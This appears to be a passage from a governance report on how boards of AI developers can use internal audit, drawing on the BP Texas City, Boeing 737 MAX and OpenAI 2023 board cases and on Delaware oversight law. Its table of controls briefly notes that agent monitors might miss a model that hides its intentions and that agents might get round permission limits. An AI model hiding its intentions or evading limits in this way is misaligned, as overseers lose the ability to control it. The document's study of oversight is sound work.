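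A report on a model's behaviour could follow the same approach, listing the attacks, the number of attempts, which ones succeeded and how often the model seemed to recognise a test. Without the reassurance of an opinion, directors would have to judge the results themselves, which is much easier if some of them understand capability tests. They would also be less likely to mistake 300 trials without a failure for proof that the model is safe.

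### What a committee may rely on

The table assumes a competent auditor with access to all four kinds of evidence. With less access, the committee should rely on less.

| Control | What the committee may rely on | What it should not conclude | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off before release or internal use | Reasonable assurance that the right person signed on time during the period | That the decision was right | Automatically at each launch; full audit every year |
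| Match between the tested and released model | Reasonable assurance, if the auditor compares fingerprints | That the tests were any good | At every release |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Limited assurance on the method; a factual report of the results | That the model lacks a dangerous ability | For every major model |
| Misuse filter | A measured failure rate for the listed kinds of attack | That it will stop new attacks at the same rate | Every quarter and after any new jailbreak |
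| Monitoring of AI agents | Reasonable assurance that monitors cover every listed system; a factual report on how many planted attacks they caught | That they would catch a model that hides its intentions | Coverage continuously; planted attacks every quarter |
| Limits on what agents may do | Reasonable assurance that the company applied the approved permissions | That an agent can't find a way round them | After every change in permissions or model |
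| Security of model weights | Reasonable assurance on access lists, software updates and logs | That a well-funded state could not steal the weights | Access continuously; attempted break-ins at least every year |
| Incident response | Limited assurance, based on drills and past incidents | That staff will cope with an incident nobody has imagined | Every year and after each serious incident |

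## Whether boards act on what they are told

A report that a misuse filter has failed protects people only if someone then fixes the filter or withdraws the model. Schuett argues that internal audit would give directors a more accurate understanding of the risk. It probably would, but directors who understand it can still accept a weak promise from management, wait for more facts or decide that a delay would cost too much.

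AI developers rarely publish board papers, so most of the evidence comes from disasters in other industries, where investigators and courts obtained the documents. These cases over-represent failure, because inquiries are rarely held when a board acts on an audit report and prevents an accident.

### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of a federal agency, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) examined how BP managed safety at all five of its American refineries, rather than what caused the explosion. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people.

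BP already audited its refineries, but nearly all the auditors were BP employees. They needed ten years' experience but no training in auditing. They typically spent one week on each refinery, mainly checking that it had the management systems the law required. The panel saw no sign that BP used these audits to find out whether those systems made the refineries safer.

The auditors sent their final report to the refinery's manager and its safety staff. The manager largely decided how to respond and when to call a problem fixed, and nobody from outside the refinery checked until the next audit, usually three years later. At four of the five refineries, auditors found the same kinds of problems in consecutive audits. BP would clear a backlog of overdue equipment inspections without dealing with the cause, and the backlog would grow again. BP's chief executive, John Browne, later admitted to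 "a stubbornness around getting things done."

Senior executives saw few of these findings. Managers combined the figures as they passed them up, so the division's leaders no longer received separate results for each refinery. BP also judged safety mainly by injury rates, which mostly reflect accidents such as slips and falls. Those rates were improving, and BP wrongly took this as a sign that it was controlling the risk of explosions. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its directors assumed that the model weights were secure because the filter blocked many harmful requests.

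BP's directors received warnings. Management reported on health and safety every year to a board committee, the Environment and Ethics Assurance Committee. In the 2002 report, managers wrote that parts of BP might not be fully following the company's own rules. In 2003, they reported cases of non-compliance. In 2004, they told the committee that breaking basic safety rules was still widely tolerated, with no material improvement.

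Each time, management also told the committee what it planned to do. The panel concluded that these plans hadn't worked, since much the same problem came back three years in a row. It found that the board had not ensured, as best practice requires, that management ran an effective system for preventing major accidents, but it did not find that directors had broken the law. The panel never met the board and saw only parts of the committee's minutes, so it is unclear how hard the directors questioned management.

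The form of the warnings probably made them easier to live with. A committee that hears about "tolerance of non-compliance" can ask management to try harder, and management can promise to. If an auditor had told the directors that one refinery had 40 overdue inspections, including 12 that the previous auditors had also found, they could have demanded a date for each and sent someone to check. (These numbers are invented.)

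After the explosion, BP moved refinery audits to a new central group. It planned to hire about half the auditors from outside and to report overdue fixes as far up as the chief executive. The panel also told BP's board to hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report annually to the directors on BP's progress. BP said it would adopt the panel's recommendations, according to Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions*. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which had called for the panel, also wanted BP to appoint a director with expertise in preventing such accidents.

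The board appointed a member of the panel, Duane Wilson, as its monitor in 2007. But in 2009, federal inspectors proposed fines of $87 million over hazards at Texas City, including many that BP had agreed to fix after the explosion there. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. Wilson's job covered only the American refineries, not drilling. An AI developer's monitoring would have a similar gap if it covered released models but not those still in training.

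### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing's directors received much less information about safety than BP's did. The fullest account is *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a Delaware ruling on whether shareholders could sue the directors. At that stage the judge had to accept the shareholders' specific allegations as true. The directors later settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were correct.

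The 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which could easily give false readings. Boeing staff calculated that a failure could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but they assumed the pilot would respond within four. In 2015, an engineer asked whether one faulty sensor could cause a problem. Middle managers handled such concerns through an internal Safety Review Board, which had no way of reporting to the directors.

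The executive in charge of Boeing's internal auditors reported to both the chief executive and the audit committee, the kind of direct line that supporters of internal audit recommend. But the auditors planned their work from an annual list of the company's main risks, which mostly concerned production and finance. According to the shareholders, the audit committee never discussed the 737 MAX's safety between the start of its development and its grounding in 2019.

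The following dates show how little changed after the first crash:

| Date | What happened | What directors heard or did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed, killing 189 people | Management told them nothing for a week |
| Soon afterwards | The US aviation regulator estimated that MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years without a fix; Boeing's own analysis agreed | On 5 November, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told them that the company believed the planes were safe |
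| 12–13 November | The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS | Muilenburg told them that the article was false |
| 23 November | Management held a call about the crash | Directors could choose whether to join; nobody took minutes |
| 16–17 December | The board held its regular meeting | They gave five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters |
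| 25 February 2019 | The board discussed a legal update | They put off any investigation, generally until regulators had finished theirs |
| 10 March | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people | Muilenburg emailed them the next day to express confidence in the plane |
| 13 March | The regulator grounded the 737 MAX | They discussed grounding it for the first time, after the regulator had acted |

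The directors had a warning in November from a newspaper article. One of them sent Muilenburg a summary of it and said he was sure Muilenburg would brief the board. The board was therefore relying on the executive whose decisions the article had called into question. An auditor with direct access to the board could have shown the directors Boeing's risk analysis. They might still have left the planes flying, but Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding them soon after the first crash.

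In April 2019, Boeing's board spent over two hours on the 737 MAX and set up a temporary committee to examine how the company designed and built planes. The board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee in August on the temporary committee's advice. From September, employees could raise concerns with the board through a new safety organisation, and by late October directors were receiving regular safety reports. But only one director attended more than half of the temporary committee's 18 fact-finding sessions with experts.

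In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the plane without four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The safety committee had existed for more than four years by then. It may have helped prevent other accidents, but it hadn't ensured that the factory followed its own procedures.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors took much more drastic action, but it failed. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes. Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection.

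Some of the reported disputes were about release approvals. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found an approval for only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. An employee told an independent director about the test in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it.

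An auditor could have checked both matters by comparing a list of launches with a list of approvals. Instead, the directors relied heavily on Ilya Sutskever, a fellow director and OpenAI's chief scientist. He testified under oath in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, based largely on material from another executive, Mira Murati. He conceded that some of his knowledge was second-hand. He hadn't shown the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

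The directors gave the public almost no explanation for dismissing Altman. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. The firm concluded that the directors had been free to dismiss him, but that his conduct didn't require it. It also concluded that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the decision. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check these conclusions against the evidence.

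A written audit finding might not have saved the directors' jobs, because the employees had a lot of money at stake and many were loyal to Altman. But it would have included his response and evidence the directors could show to employees and investors. It could also have let the board take a smaller step, such as suspending a product found to lack an approval and ordering a review of the others.

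### Disclosure times in OpenAI's 2026 incidents

The timing of a report can matter as much as its accuracy. In the Hugging Face case, the public can work out when some OpenAI employees first noticed a problem, but not when a director first heard about it.

OpenAI told the Australian government about access to a Medicare portal. Such a notice doesn't show whether directors knew first or had any say in what the company did next. A company could meet every legal deadline for telling outsiders about an incident even if its safety committee learned of it from the news.

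For each serious incident, a developer should therefore record when:

- software or staff first noticed something unusual
- someone understood that a model had caused it
- a director heard about it
- the company told the victim and the authorities

An auditor could compare these times every quarter. If staff took ten days to understand an alert, the company probably needs better monitoring. If they understood it within an hour but no director heard about it for ten days, better monitoring won't help, and the committee should ask who held the information back.

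### What directors must do under Delaware law

Anthropic, OpenAI's commercial company and Boeing are all Delaware corporations. Delaware courts have developed directors' duty of oversight through a series of cases, beginning with one about the healthcare company Caremark in 1996. Zurn explains that directors can breach this duty by completely failing to set up a system for reporting on the company's central risks, or by setting one up and then deliberately ignoring its reports.

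In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court said directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor risks as central to the business as food safety. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had also seen warning signs that never reached the directors.

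Zurn found the allegations against Boeing's directors remarkably similar to those against Blue Bell's. Boeing's directors argued that they had followed the regulator's review of the 737 MAX, but she held that complying with regulations didn't show that the board had its own system for monitoring safety. She also wrote that Blue Bell's failings were not a checklist for judging other boards, and that boards have wide discretion over how to monitor risks. An AI developer's directors could therefore use an audit committee or a safety committee, but relying entirely on what the chief executive chose to tell them would be a legal risk.

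These claims rarely succeed. The judge in the original case called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporate law for a plaintiff to win. Shareholders must show that directors knew they were failing in their duty, not just that they were careless. They also need specific facts before they can question anyone under oath. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* notes that courts have since applied the Blue Bell principles to a drug company and a car parts company. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) likewise places the Boeing ruling in a series of cases about product safety. But a ruling that a case may continue does not find a director liable.

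JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* describes the settlement that followed Zurn's ruling. Insurers paid Boeing rather than the families of the people who died, because the directors owed this duty to the company and its shareholders. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise.

An AI developer's directors might face less pressure than Boeing's did. A private company's shareholders are mostly investors and employees, who may not want to sue the board while the shares are rising. Delaware courts have also been reluctant to hold directors liable for ordinary business risks, as Citigroup's shareholders found in 2009 when they sued over subprime mortgage losses. But state laws now require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, so directors will find it harder to call a broken safety promise an ordinary business risk when it also breaks the law.

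### How a written finding changes directors' exposure

Suppose an auditor writes to the safety committee that the one-hour hacking test is too short, and the company releases the model anyway. Criminals then use it to shut down a hospital network. Whether shareholders have a good claim depends largely on what the directors did with the finding:

| What the documents show | Likely strength of a claim against directors |
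|---|---|
| The board never arranged to hear about model safety | Fairly strong, as at Blue Bell and Boeing |
| The board had a sensible reporting system, but an executive hid the finding | Usually weak, because the directors tried |
| Directors questioned the auditor, required extra monitoring and recorded why they approved the release | Usually weak, even if the decision was wrong |
| Directors received the finding and did nothing | Much stronger, because they knew about the problem |

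Once directors have received a written finding, they can't easily claim they didn't know about it. Lawyers may therefore advise auditors to give bad news by phone, or to describe a serious failure as an "opportunity for improvement". Directors would then have less information when deciding on the release, and might not gain much legal protection either.

Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) points out that the court drew conclusions from what was missing from Boeing's records. If none of the board documents Boeing handed over showed directors discussing safety, the judge could reasonably infer that they had not discussed it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) therefore stresses keeping records that the company can show to shareholders. Since 2025, Delaware law has mostly limited shareholders'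 inspections to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so those records matter even more.

A written finding can also protect directors who respond to it properly. Delaware law generally lets them rely in good faith on reports from officers and carefully chosen experts. But this gives them a reason to prefer a reassuring auditor, whose report could help them in court even if it did not improve the filter.

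### Audits that comfort directors

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't judge the work they are supposed to check, so they check the organisation's system for controlling that work. Managers respond by producing the kind of records auditors like to see, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures everyone without telling them much. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame the particular auditor and demand more audits, instead of asking whether an audit could have found the problem.

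A release gate could easily become a formality if the auditor confirmed every signature but nobody asked whether the hacking test was any good.

Supporters of auditing can reply that the disasters above happened because audits were missing or managers ignored them. This is a good reply for Boeing, whose auditors apparently never examined the safety of the 737 MAX. It also fits OpenAI in 2023, where nobody independent seems to have checked the release approvals on the board's behalf.

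BP is a harder case for them. Its own investigators concluded that auditors at Texas City had focused on documented systems rather than what workers actually did. Managers also marked problems as fixed when the cause remained, so the paperwork was completed but the refinery was not much safer. Power's theory explains this well, and more audits of the same kind would probably have produced more paperwork.

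Even BP's weak audits repeatedly found overdue inspections. If the directors had received those findings for each refinery and insisted on proof of each fix, they would have had a much better chance of noticing the danger. Without audits, they would have had only management's assurances to rely on.

A safety committee can check whether its audits have become a formality. Once a year, it could ask the chief audit executive how many problems reported as fixed the audit team retested, how many of those fixes had failed, and which releases or other decisions changed because of a finding. If no decision changed in two years at a company that releases a major model every few months, the directors should ask an outsider to examine the audits.
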